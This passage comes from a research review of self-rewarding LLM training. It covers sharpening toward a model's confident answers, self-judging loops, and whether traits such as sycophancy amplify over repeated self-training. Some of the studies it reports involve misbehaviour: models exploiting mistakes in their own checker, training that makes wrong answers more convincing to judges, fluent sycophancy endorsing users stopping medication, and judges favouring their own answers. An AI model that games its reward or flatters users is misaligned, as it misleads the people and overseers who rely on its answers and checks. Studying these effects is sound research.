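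| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, Math500 | Qwen2.5-3B, Minerva | Llama-3.2-3B, Math500 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.3 | 23.0 | 38.2 | 29.5 | 9.4 |
| Power sampling (α = 4) | 65.8 | 30.7 | 46.3 | 27.6 | 6.9 |
| Beam search | 69.2 | 24.6 | 44.8 | 30.0 | 6.7 |
| Sharpening, stopped early | 63.5 | 25.2 | 40.9 | 35.4 | 13.6 |
| Sharpening, end of training | 19.6 | 10.4 | 1.9 | 12.0 | 4.9 |
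| Task reward, end of training | 66.9 | 27.2 | 51.5 | 40.9 | 16.6 |

Training the model to sharpen its distribution always led to collapse eventually, while training on the task reward kept its gains. Stopping early avoided the collapse, as it did with confidence rewards, but Mittal and colleagues could see the decline because they had correct answers to check against.

Their broader claim, that the task reward consistently beats sharpening, is too strong for the easier tests. Without any training, beam search scored higher than training on the task reward on Math500 with the Qwen model, and power sampling scored higher on Minerva. The model's most probable answers to these problems are often right, and a modest search finds them.

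### The pull toward short responses

In the 4B model's sharpening run, the reward rose steadily while accuracy first climbed and then fell sharply. The collapse therefore came from an objective whose best solution is bad, not from faulty optimisation.

This happens because using the probability of the whole response as the reward can favour short responses heavily. A 300-token solution with an average probability of 95% per token has a total probability of about two in ten million. A useless five-token reply with a probability of only 10% per token is about 50 times as likely, at one in 100,000. Given enough training, a model that maximises whole-response probability learns to stop almost immediately.

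Mittal and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the advantage of stopping. They made the model write up to the length limit every time and counted every token, including those after the response would normally end. Sharpening then became far more stable. The Qwen model finished at 60.0% on Math500 instead of 19.6%, and the Llama model at 44.5% instead of 1.9%. Both ended above their starting scores but below the scores reached with the task reward.

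This undercuts an assumption in the proofs of Huang and colleagues, that the model's most probable response is a good one. Their sampling experiments could still succeed because they picked the most probable of only 50 ordinary responses, which seldom include an abnormally short one. Karan and Du's sampler also avoided the problem. Its solutions on MATH500 averaged 679 tokens, longer than the starting model's 600. Mittal and colleagues conclude that sampling methods succeed in large part because they search too weakly to reach the true optimum.

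The degree of sharpening also matters. In tempered sampling with no task reward, mild sharpening (α = 1.25) did not harm the Qwen 3B model, which ended at 61.7% on Math500, but strong sharpening (α = 4) left it at 19.8%. Adding a strong external task reward (β = 0.0001) at α = 4 prevented this drop, and the model ended at 65.6%.

### Harder problems

With the 4B model on competition problems, power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling on all three test sets, which included AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Sharpening by training, stopped early, did better than both sampling methods. Training on the task reward did best, scoring 32.2% on AIME 2025 at the end of training, compared with 28.5% for early-stopped sharpening. The 5.5-point gap on AIME 2024 amounts to fewer than two of its 30 problems, but the methods ranked in the same order on every set.

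Gentle sharpening through tempered sampling with α = 1.25 came surprisingly close, ending at 35.2% on AIME 2024 and 15.3% on HMMT 2025. Training did not collapse, and the reward used no known answers. The share of AIME 2024 problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts also rose, from 45.6% to 62.2%. It should not have risen so much if training only concentrated probability on the answer that was already most likely for each problem. The rise might come from changes that carry over from one problem to another, as in the single-problem experiments of He and colleagues.

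### Whether outside rewards add abilities

The ceiling on sharpening matters less if training on known answers also only selects from what the starting model can already produce. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. According to Tomihari and Sato, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that training on checkable answers often helps when k is small, but that the starting model can overtake the trained one when k is large. Training had apparently made the model more reliable at reaching answers in ways it already could, while losing some of the rarer ways. Liu and colleagues (2025) replied that models trained for much longer can outperform their starting models even at large k.

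Mittal and colleagues found both patterns. On Math500, the task reward raised Qwen2.5-3B's single-answer score by almost nine points but raised its pass@16 only from 87.5% to 87.9%. On AIME 2024, it raised the 4B model's pass@16 from 45.6% to 66.7%. Sixteen attempts are too few to settle the dispute, because the effect Yue and colleagues reported appears with more attempts.

Some of the lost variety may come from the way people write the objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the identity

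$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

where p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and (1 − p)^k is the chance of failing k times in a row. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves only the k = 1 term. The paper's method includes higher terms as well, which gives more weight to problems that the model rarely solves, and it needs up to 20 times fewer samples at test time than GRPO to do equally well. A drop in pass@k after training may therefore be a defect of one objective, and poor evidence of a general limit on reinforcement learning.

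Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined more directly what training on known answers had changed. Their training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the untrained model write the solutions, but used the trained model's most probable next token wherever it differed from the untrained model's. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

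The score also depended on which tokens were borrowed. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues kept the same opening but used the untrained model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, the score reached only 14.7%, against 18.4% with the trained model's tokens. They also found that the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems in at least one of 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so training had removed some coverage that the untrained model could restore.

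The model trained with an external reward prefers tokens that the starting model ranked lower. This does not prove that the reward does more than sharpen, because sharpening whole responses can also change which token ranks first, as when "Always" overtook "Sometimes" in the lying example. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require a reliable sample from the power distribution on these problems, which the available sampler could not produce.

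### What small models leave open

The models in these training comparisons have at most eight billion parameters, and most runs lasted several hundred steps on mathematics. Frontier systems at the end of 2026 are much larger, and their developers train them for longer on many kinds of task, including tool use. The small-model results therefore cannot establish how much sharpening could improve such systems. The right answer will more often be a stronger starting model's most likely answer, so sharpening can help on more problems, but its developers will also want it to solve problems where a wrong answer is still more likely.

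A pass@k curve from a small model cannot show that a frontier system's abilities were all present before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues' result suggests that whether training adds abilities depends on how long it lasts. It is equally hard to predict a larger model's habits from a smaller one's. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models benefited less from random rewards and that results differed sharply between model families, so Qwen's frequent use of Python does not show which tendencies training would amplify in a larger model. The bias toward short responses is more likely to carry over, because multiplying probabilities penalises length at any scale.

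The comparison with an external reward is also harder to interpret for values than for mathematics. In mathematics, the known answer shows how much the model's own judgement missed. If people's ratings of moral answers replaced the known answer, they would bring the raters' values into training. A gap between the two rewards would then reflect disagreement with the raters as much as any limit on what the model could develop by itself.

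## Experiments that reward a model by its own judgements

A model can give a high grade to an answer it seldom produces, so rewarding it by its own judgements tests the sharpening account more severely than rewarding its confidence does. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Yuan and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama 2 70B using its own grades.

### What the first loop achieved

Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 compare successive models' answers to 256 prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and they counted the pair as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. M2 beat M1 on 55.5% of the prompts and lost on 11.7%. M3 beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. In the table, agreement is the share of answer pairs that the model's grades ranked the same way as human raters did. The win rate is against GPT-4 Turbo, again with GPT-4 as the judge.

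| Model | Agreement with human rankings | Win rate | Answer length relative to M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 78.7% | 9.9% | 1.0 |
| M2 | 80.4% | 15.4% | 1.4 |
| M3 | 81.7% | 20.4% | 2.3 |

The model's grading improved even though the loop supplied no new grading examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became better at following instructions in general, which helped it follow the instruction to grade. But the grading examples that the researchers had checked against human rankings improved the judge far more than the loop did. Without those examples, the model's agreement with human rankings was 65.1%. Adding them raised agreement by 13.6 percentage points, and two rounds of self-judged training raised it by another 3.0.

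The wording of the judging prompt mattered even more. When the researchers replaced their additive scale with one that described five levels of quality, agreement in the model without grading examples was only 26.6%. So people had largely decided what counted as a good answer before the loop began.

The growth in length may come from the rubric, which gives points for covering the whole question and answering comprehensively. Yuan and colleagues warn that evaluators tend to rate longer answers more highly, so length may also have inflated the win rates. They did not test whether the model's grades favoured length itself. The results therefore cannot show whether training taught the model to write the longer answers that M1 already preferred as a judge, or whether the preference for length grew from one round to the next.

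The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning on the everyday requests in AlpacaEval, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between M1 and M3. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helped the model make better use of what it already knew, which fits the sharpening account. They stopped at M3 and did not evaluate safety.

### Judges that change from round to round

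The loop proved less stable with smaller models. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, tried it on versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 with about seven billion parameters. When these models graded answers in writing, performance fell in the first round. The main experiments therefore used a reward computed from probabilities,

$$r(y)=\log\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where π₀ is the original model and π_t is the current one. This is a confidence reward, but it measures how much more likely a response has become since training began, not how likely it is now. A response that has risen from 1% to 2% earns more than one that has stayed at 50%, so the reward need not sharpen the distribution in the narrow sense. Before the first round, the only thing that separates the two models is fine-tuning on about 3,400 human-written examples. The loop therefore starts by pushing the model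 further in the direction that those examples had already moved it.

On five tests of science, common sense and school mathematics, Llama-3's average accuracy rose from 80.2% to 81.0% in the first round, then slipped to 80.7% in the second. Llama-2's fell from 49.4% to 48.0% and then to 40.1%, but reached 59.4% when a separate reward model, helped by known answers, ranked the answers instead. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to forcing the model to choose between answers of similar quality, which produces unreliable labels whose errors build up over the rounds. When Llama-3's M1 and M2 each ranked the same five answers, they agreed on both the best and the worst only 3% of the time, compared with 5% for random rankings.

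CREAM gives less weight to rankings that change. It has the current model and its predecessor rank the same answers and calculates C, the share of answer pairs that both put in the same order. Training then minimises

$$C\,L(\text{best over worst})+(1-C)\,L(\text{worst over best})$$

where L is the DPO loss for the stated preference. If C is 1, this is ordinary DPO. If C is 0.5, the two terms balance and the model learns no preference between the answers. After two rounds of this training, Llama-3 reached 83.4% and Llama-2 reached 50.5%. M2 and M3 agreed on 92% of pairs for Llama-3, compared with 46% without the correction.

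The large changes in these judges between rounds look more like noise than a new standard, because their rankings agreed no better than chance. CREAM's correction would also slow a drift toward a coherent new standard, because it discounts any preference the previous model did not share.

Small models' written verdicts remain unreliable. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) compares ways of scoring answers for DPO training on GSM8K. Scores from a strong judge raised accuracy by 7.7 points, a reward for low entropy by 3.3 and the model's own verdicts by 1.5, while random scores lowered it by 0.1. When the model was trained with another method that uses the full ranking of answers instead of just the best and worst, its own verdicts reduced accuracy to 55.4%, well below where it started. Its verdicts had a weak negative correlation with the strong judge's, and fitting the full ranking probably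 taught the model more of that error.

### A model that checks its own arithmetic

Judging one's own work should be most useful where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. To test this, He and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can reach 19 from 3, 5 and 8 with 3 × 8 − 5. An expression may take many attempts to find but only one calculation to check.

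Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained on 4,000 puzzles in three separate versions of the experiment, each with a different reward. In the first, the reward came from the model checking each of its own solutions in a separate prompt and answering true or false. The second rewarded the model's confidence, measured by average log-probability, and the third used a program that checked whether the solution was right. On 1,000 held-out puzzles, both models became more accurate with self-checking than with the confidence reward.

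He and colleagues describe the training reward ambiguously. In one sentence they write that the true scoring function computed the scores, but elsewhere they call the model's self-check the proxy reward "used during training". Their results make sense only if the self-check supplied the reward. The reward's agreement with the truth dipped around step 200, as the model began to exploit mistakes in its own checking, then recovered and stayed above 50%. A reward from the true scoring function would have agreed with the truth throughout. Success also depended on the wording of the checking prompt, which would have made no difference if the true scoring function had supplied the reward.

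He and colleagues nevertheless class self-checking as an external reward, alongside compilers and proof checkers, because it exploits the difference in difficulty between finding a solution and checking one. But a compiler's checks stay the same as the model changes, whereas here the model being trained alone decided whether a solution passed, so the reward was a judgement reward.

If self-checking counts as external, He and colleagues' conclusion about rewards from within the model does not apply to it, and its success is no objection to the sharpening account. If it counts as a self-reward, then at least one self-reward seems to do more than amplify existing preferences. That would count against sharpening in the narrow sense as a general account of self-rewards, but not in the broad sense, because training still moved the model toward answers that its own checks favoured.

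The result is only suggestive, even as an objection to the narrow claim. Average log-probability was one of the rewards that led to repetitive text in the earlier comparison, and majority voting would have been a stronger baseline. He et al. also do not show that the solutions that gained probability were initially less likely than others.

People supplied the standard in this experiment. In the more detailed checking prompt, they told the model to confirm that the expression used each given number exactly once, no other numbers and only ordinary arithmetic operators, and then to calculate the result and compare it with the target. The 1.7B base model learned with this prompt but not with a shorter one. An instruction-tuned version learned with either, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. Nobody can break honesty or kindness down into such mechanical steps, so a prompt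 about values would leave the model to interpret much more of the standard itself.

### How close self-judgement comes to known answers

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, gave models only unlabelled puzzles and measured how much of the benefit of known answers the models could get by judging their own work. In these Knights and Knaves puzzles, each person always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which from their statements. The researchers trained Gemma 3 models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with up to eight.

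Each model judged every answer several times. The answers it consistently accepted became the preferred answers in DPO pairs, and those it consistently rejected became the dispreferred ones. In a second version, the model revised rejected answers after feedback, and each pair consisted of a rejected answer and a revision that passed. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The "Verdicts" column shows the best result from several acceptance thresholds.

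| Model size | Before training | Verdicts | Verdicts with revision | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12 billion | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The best self-judged method produced 13% as much gain as using known answers in the smallest model, 72% as much in the middle one and 87% as much in the largest. The smallest model's feedback often turned right answers into wrong ones.

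The near match at 12 billion parameters is less impressive than it looks, because the last column shows only one round of training on known answers. Qi and colleagues also trained the 4B model for a second round after a first self-judged one. It reached 53.2% when the second round used known answers, but only 43.3% when it used the model's own verdicts. A third self-judged round raised accuracy to 44.1% with the best acceptance threshold, but the other three thresholds gave between 40.4% and 42.6%, below the best self-judged second-round result. Someone without known answers would have no reliable way to pick the best threshold.

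Puzzles with six to eight people remained hard. The 4B model solved 10.3% of them before training, and no purely self-judged method raised that above 21%. One self-judged round followed by a round with known answers raised it to 30.2%. The 12B model improved only from 24.4% to 27.5% with self-judged training, but known answers did no better, at 27.0%, so the model's poor judgement cannot fully explain the small gain.

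Qi and colleagues regard their results as support for the sharpening account, because training raised accuracy on single attempts but left pass@32 largely unchanged. The models had mostly become more reliable at solving puzzles they could already solve at least once in 32 attempts. This pattern does not show which kind of sharpening took place. A right answer that starts at 10% will almost always appear in 32 attempts, even if a wrong answer starts at 60%, so training could make the right answer the more likely of the two without much effect on pass@32.

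The gains were smaller when training used 20,000 broader reasoning questions, some asking for proofs or scientific explanations. The 4B model's score on MATH500 rose from 75.8% to 77.4%. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not reliably tell sound reasoning from plausible but flawed reasoning, though they could not rule out that the change in questions had an effect. Moral arguments are probably at least as hard for a model to check.

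### Answers that become more convincing

If a judge mistakes plausible answers for right ones, training on its judgements can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K problems in an answer format that suppressed its reasoning and kept accuracy low. The model judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and DPO training favoured those it accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

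To find out whether the writing or the judging had changed, Zhou had the original model judge wrong answers written before and after training, using a smaller set of problems. It accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones. The judge was the same, so the wrong answers must have become more convincing to it. Training had sharpened the model in the broad sense without making it more accurate. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and kept the rest of the procedure the same, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's acceptance rate hardly changed relative to accuracy.

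Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the model's wrong answers after training than before. These included Llama and Gemma models and larger Qwen models. A panel of three models from different families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44%. If the same happened with values, a model could learn to sound more principled without becoming so, and a second model might not detect this.

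The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so the problem is worst where a model often fails. With step-by-step reasoning, the 4B model was right 84% of the time on a related set of problems, and after training the gap was only nine points. Much stronger models make few mistakes on school mathematics, but they could still make many convincing errors on tasks that are hard for them.

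Zhou's remedy is to make the judge commit to its own answer before it assesses the writer's. The judge then accepted almost no wrong answers, and the method still worked when these stricter verdicts became the training reward. But if an answer passes only when it matches one that the model reached independently, the reward is close to a measure of agreement among the model's own samples, which is a confidence reward. It helped here because the judge solved most of the problems that the writer, in its restricted format, got wrong. On a moral question, the same procedure would reinforce the opinion that the model reaches when it answers as a judge, whether or not that opinion is sound.

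### Whether models favour their own answers

A judgement reward could also resemble a confidence reward if the judge favours text like its own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had rated about equally good. They measured how often each model chose its own answer in both orders, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models.

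Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three showed no clear bias. The differences ranged from 31 percentage points in favour (LongCat-Flash-Chat) to 23 points against (Claude Sonnet 4.5). Self-preference is therefore not universal among language models, so a developer would have to measure it in the model that does the judging.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that many earlier measurements mistook uncertainty for self-preference. A model that gets a question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, so it will sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often chose that one too, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline.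 The excess was still about 20 points for two of the largest models on multiple-choice questions. The objection applies less directly to Yang and colleagues, who compared answers of similar quality and already subtracted a baseline from other models' answers.

Both studies compare a model's answers with those of other models, whereas in a self-judging loop every candidate comes from the same model. Self-preference would affect such a loop only if the judge also preferred the model's more typical answers to its less typical ones, which neither study tested. Researchers could check this before training by having the starting model grade a sample of its own answers and comparing the grades with the answers' log-probabilities. If the correlation were strong and positive, the judgement reward would probably have much the same effect as a log-probability reward. With a weak or negative correlation,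 training on its own judgements could shift the model away from its usual answers.

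## Experiments on whether traits grow when a model is trained on its own outputs

Sycophancy and superstition can't be scored against correct answers, so experiments on them have to compare how much of the trait a model shows before and after training on its own outputs. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test so far. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, and in most of the paper's runs the trait stayed level or faded. Traits grew reliably only under one form of preference training.

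### Copying a trait from one model to the next

Roe and colleagues studied seven traits: bliss (a mystical, effusive tone), luckiness (superstitious optimism), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, misalignment (such as reckless financial advice) and pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA. They thought pessimism about NVIDIA was too narrow to survive many rounds of copying, so they scored general caution instead.

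They first trained a model on a small set of examples that displayed the trait. This seeded model answered everyday requests for advice, a new model was trained to imitate its answers, and the cycle repeated. Each new model started from the original, unseeded one, so the trait could pass between models only through the text. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100, both for the trait and for coherence. A run counted as amplification if the trait score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's. One high score in a late cycle is enough to meet this threshold, so noise can be mistaken for growth. A run whose seeded model scores above 85 cannot meet it.

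With this kind of supervised fine-tuning, growth was sensitive to tiny changes in the amount of data. Luckiness grew when the seed set had 24 examples and each cycle used 30 or 40 new answers, but with 26 seed examples it almost vanished by the sixth cycle. More data kept traits stable without strengthening them. Bliss stayed roughly level with 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, and in some runs it lasted for at least 20 cycles. Roe and colleagues also trained models on free-form documents to simulate, on a small scale, pretraining on web text written by earlier models. They tested three of the traits this way and saw growth in 12 of 270 trials.

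They then repeated some of the fine-tuning runs in which a trait had grown, using new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 attempts when they reused the same seeded model, and in one of 170 when they also retrained that model. Some decline was likely because they had selected runs in which the trait grew. The result of one in 170 also partly reflects failures to implant the trait. For hopelessness, increasing the number of seed examples from 14 to 16 was enough to move a model from barely showing the trait to showing it strongly, so a retrained model often had almost no hopelessness to pass on.

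When fine-tuning strengthened a trait, the model's text usually became incoherent. The model with the strongest "lucky" trait wrote mostly emojis, and models with a strong "hopeless" trait repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues regard this incoherence as a natural safeguard, since nobody would keep using such a model. Sycophancy is a worrying exception, because in the runs where it grew, the models stayed fluent while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication.

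It makes sense that imitation rarely strengthened a trait, because it doesn't select for answers that show more of the trait. Each new model also starts from a model that wasn't seeded with the trait and copies its predecessor imperfectly, so the trait tends to fade.

### Preferring the latest model by rule

Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues seeded a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with 100 preference pairs, then trained it with DPO for several cycles, each continuing from the previous cycle's weights. In every pair, the preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model. Luckiness and bliss rose strongly, misanthropy rose moderately and misalignment barely rose. The table compares this with the other forms of training.

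| Training | Each cycle starts from | Effect on traits |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating chat answers | Original model | Mostly level or fading |
| Imitating documents | Original model | Grew in 12 of 270 trials |
| Imitating documents | Previous model | No growth |
| DPO | Previous model | Grew under a wide range of settings |
| DPO | Original model | Mostly level or fading |

Document training showed no growth even when it continued from the previous weights, so continuing was not enough by itself. Growth also seems to need a contrast between newer and older answers. Luckiness still grew when Roe and colleagues took the rejected answers from the model two cycles back instead of from the original model.

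This setup always treats the latest model's answers as preferred, whatever they contain, as a simplified way to represent users who always prefer the newest version. Because no one judges the answers, the experiment cannot show whether a model grading its own answers would favour the trait.

The rule still implies a reward. Let π₀ be the original model and π_{j−1} the latest one. Given two responses a and b, one from each model, the odds that a is the preferred one are

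$$\frac{\pi_{j-1}(a)\,\pi_0(b)}{\pi_{j-1}(b)\,\pi_0(a)}$$

DPO interprets these odds as e^(r(a) − r(b)), so the implied reward is r(y) = log(π_{j−1}(y)/π₀(y)). This is the confidence reward that the CREAM experiments computed directly. The ideal result of the next cycle is then

$$\pi_j\propto\pi_{j-1}\left(\frac{\pi_{j-1}}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\beta}\ \text{(continuing)}\qquad \pi_j\propto\pi_0\left(\frac{\pi_{j-1}}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\beta}\ \text{(restarting)}$$

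Suppose a model has only two possible answers, and seeding raises the superstitious one from 10% to 20%. With β = 1, continued training raises it to 36%, then 74%, then 99%. This is sharpening only in the broad sense, because the answer that was less likely becomes the more likely one. With restarts, its share stays at 20%.

But Roe and colleagues used β values between 0.025 and 0.4, for which the ideal result grows even with restarts. With β = 0.1, a single restarted cycle would take the superstitious answer from 20% to more than 99%. This did not happen, probably because training stopped far short of the ideal. Most cycles made one pass over at most 160 pairs. Continued training accumulates these small steps, while a restart discards them. A trait grew in only one restarted setup, which fits this explanation because it combined a large dataset with a learning rate that stayed high throughout.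 Even there, the growth stopped after the second cycle. Roe and colleagues recommend restarts as a defence against amplification, but restarts may protect less well when each cycle trains for longer.

They also measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. In every luckiness run where the trait grew, the branching factor rose at first. It later dropped sharply in the three runs that lost coherence. Narrow sharpening should have shrunk the spread of responses from the start. The model apparently became more superstitious by finding more ways to be superstitious, without settling on a stock phrase. Much shorter answers could also raise the branching factor, because it is averaged over tokens, and Roe and colleagues did see sentences shorten in this kind of training. Still, the result suggests that a trait can grow stronger while the wording becomes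 more varied.

The researchers put every trait in at the start, so these experiments test only whether a loop strengthens an existing trait. They used small datasets and two model families, Qwen3 and Llama 3, with at most 70 billion parameters. Developers of frontier systems may update a model many times on feedback from users who like to be flattered. That process is closer to the continued DPO runs than to the restarted ones.

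### What repeated copying converges to

The expectation that self-training must amplify biases comes partly from research on iterated learning, which began as a model of how languages evolve. Each learner in a chain learns from the previous learner's examples, then produces examples for the next. As *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) recounts, if the learners are ideal Bayesians, the chain eventually converges to their prior, meaning the beliefs they held before they saw any examples, no matter what the first learner knew.

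In 2024, Ren, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, applied this idea to language models. A hypothesis h in their theory is a way of answering, such as being concise or liking rhyme. A learner with prior P₀ who sees data d updates to

$$P(h\mid d)\propto p(d\mid h)\,P_0(h)$$

Each learner adopts the most probable hypothesis and uses it to write data for the next. Ren and colleagues prove that after enough generations every learner assigns all its probability to a single hypothesis, which lies at a peak of the prior. If the prior gives 60% to one way of answering and 40% to another, the classical chain ends up producing them in that ratio, while their chain typically ends up producing only the first.

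The theory also allows for a judge, in the form of a task or filter that rules out some hypotheses after a learner learns and before it writes. The chain then settles on a peak among the remaining hypotheses. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions do not directly fit loops like that of Yuan and colleagues, in which one model evaluates another's responses. They suggest treating the evaluations as part of the data that passes down the chain.

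Roe and colleagues present their work as evidence against the idea that bias inevitably snowballs, but much of what they found fits this theory. Under the theory, the *prior's* bias prevails, so an implanted trait that the original model hardly has should fade, and it often did. Larger samples should slow the fading, because more data weakens the prior's influence, and bliss did last longer when each cycle used more answers. The disagreement is over how general amplification is. Ren and colleagues call it inevitable as long as a model keeps learning from its own samples, but some traits stayed level for 20 cycles. This does not refute a theorem about what happens after enough generations, but it makes the theorem less useful for predicting the effect of a few training rounds.

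The theorem and the experiments both suggest that repeated DPO is risky, but the theorem does not explain why. It assumes that every learner starts with the same prior. That was true of the restarted runs, in which DPO mostly failed to amplify traits. Traits grew reliably when each model started from its predecessor's weights, and therefore from a changed prior.

Some earlier evidence points the other way. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* reports that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, became more politically skewed with each cycle of training on its own political news, especially toward the right. The skew kept growing even when the researchers prevented the model's general quality from collapsing. Plain imitation can therefore amplify a leaning in at least one model. However, GPT-2 may have leaned that way already, in which case iterated learning would predict the result, whereas Roe and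 colleagues mostly tracked traits they had implanted.

Other properties rise and then fall. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on successive generations of model-written text, restarting from the base model each time. They measured compositionality, the extent to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. It rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so an experiment of three or four rounds could mistake a temporary rise for a lasting trend. Compositionality followed much the same course when the first texts were already perfectly regular, so the early rise was not just the removal of irregularities. Discarding the worst 30% of the text each time, as judged by a larger model, kept compositionality up, but discarding a random 30% did not.

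The theory's main limitation on the question of new values is that it starts with a fixed set of hypotheses, and a chain can end only at one of them. It describes well how a faint tendency might come to dominate a model, but it cannot represent a standard that was absent from the start, so it provides no evidence about whether one could arise.

### A bias that grew without any training

Another form of amplification appeared in early work on self-refinement, in which a model criticises and rewrites its answer while its weights stay fixed. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, defined self-bias as the difference between a model's score for its own output and the output's true quality. They had models refine translations from Yoruba into English ten times and keep a revision only if they scored it higher than the version before. A human rater then graded some of the results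 on a 25-point scale. GPT-4's overestimate grew from 8.1 points to 14.6 and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, while the translations got no better, although they scored higher on an automatic measure of fluency.

Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern in the selection step of a self-rewarding loop. Llama-2-7B overrated its own translation by an average of 8.8 points when it wrote only one, and by 20.9 points when it wrote 32 and picked the one it rated highest.

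These figures can rise even if the model's preferences stay the same, so their growth is weak evidence that the model came to favour its own work more. A judge that makes random errors will overrate the winner of a large group more than a single answer, because an answer is more likely to win if the judge has overrated it. The growth still matters for training, because the model learns from the selected answers. Xu and colleagues found that accurate outside feedback reduced the bias, and that in the largest Llama-2 model the bias levelled off after the fifth revision.

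### When values move during ordinary post-training

A self-judging loop normally starts with a model that developers have already fine-tuned, so it matters how firmly that training has fixed the model's values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through both stages of ordinary post-training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. They defined a model's value on a topic as its average mix of the three stances. A value in this sense need not be a standard that the model applies consistently, since the model could take the same stance on two questions for unrelated reasons.

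Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points in the smaller Llama model, and the share neared its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, barely changed the neutral share and raised support by 15 points.

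Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the preference training that follows rarely changes much, but this is too strong for two of the three methods they tried. They trained on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, and examined abortion, immigration and climate change. DPO shifted no stance on these topics by more than 13 points. The common reinforcement-learning method proximal policy optimization (PPO) raised support on climate change by 20 points. SimPO, a variant of DPO whose implicit reward is the average log-probability per token, raised it by 27, more than Alpaca had raised support on immigration.

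They attribute the small changes to the data. In standard preference datasets, the preferred and rejected answers take nearly the same stances, so training on them does little to change the model's own. When they built pairs with clearly opposed stances, preference training did reshape the model's values. The same should apply to self-judged training, where both answers in a pair come from one model. If all its answers to a question take the same stance, even a judge that strongly favours one stance has no opposing stances to choose between. Values are more likely to change on questions where the model's answers differ in stance and its grades consistently favour one side.

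In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly controlled the mix of opinions in the training data. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers, and built training sets in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples. They then compared supervised fine-tuning alone with four sequences that added DPO, GRPO or both.

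All five approaches amplified the imbalance on questions covered in training. For instance, if 70% of the examples took one group's side, the model sided with that group more than 70% of the time. The effect persisted when Liu and colleagues used the model's full answer probabilities, so it was not just a result of counting only the most likely answer to each question. The model's opinions on other questions shifted in the same direction, but less. Amplification was weakest in sequences that ended with GRPO, and it mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

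An established leaning was hard to remove except with more supervised fine-tuning. When Llama-3.1-8B already favoured one party, a second round of fine-tuning on a balanced set brought it back to the middle. DPO on a balanced set left it close to where it was, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing examples. Some training sequences that included GRPO could not restore balance with any mixture of examples. This is probably the coverage problem again, since GRPO cannot reinforce opposing answers that the model never gives.

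Smaller models trained on a partisan model's outputs also picked up its opinions, even when the training data contained no opinion questions. A model that trains on its own mathematical outputs might therefore reinforce leanings that the text doesn't express.

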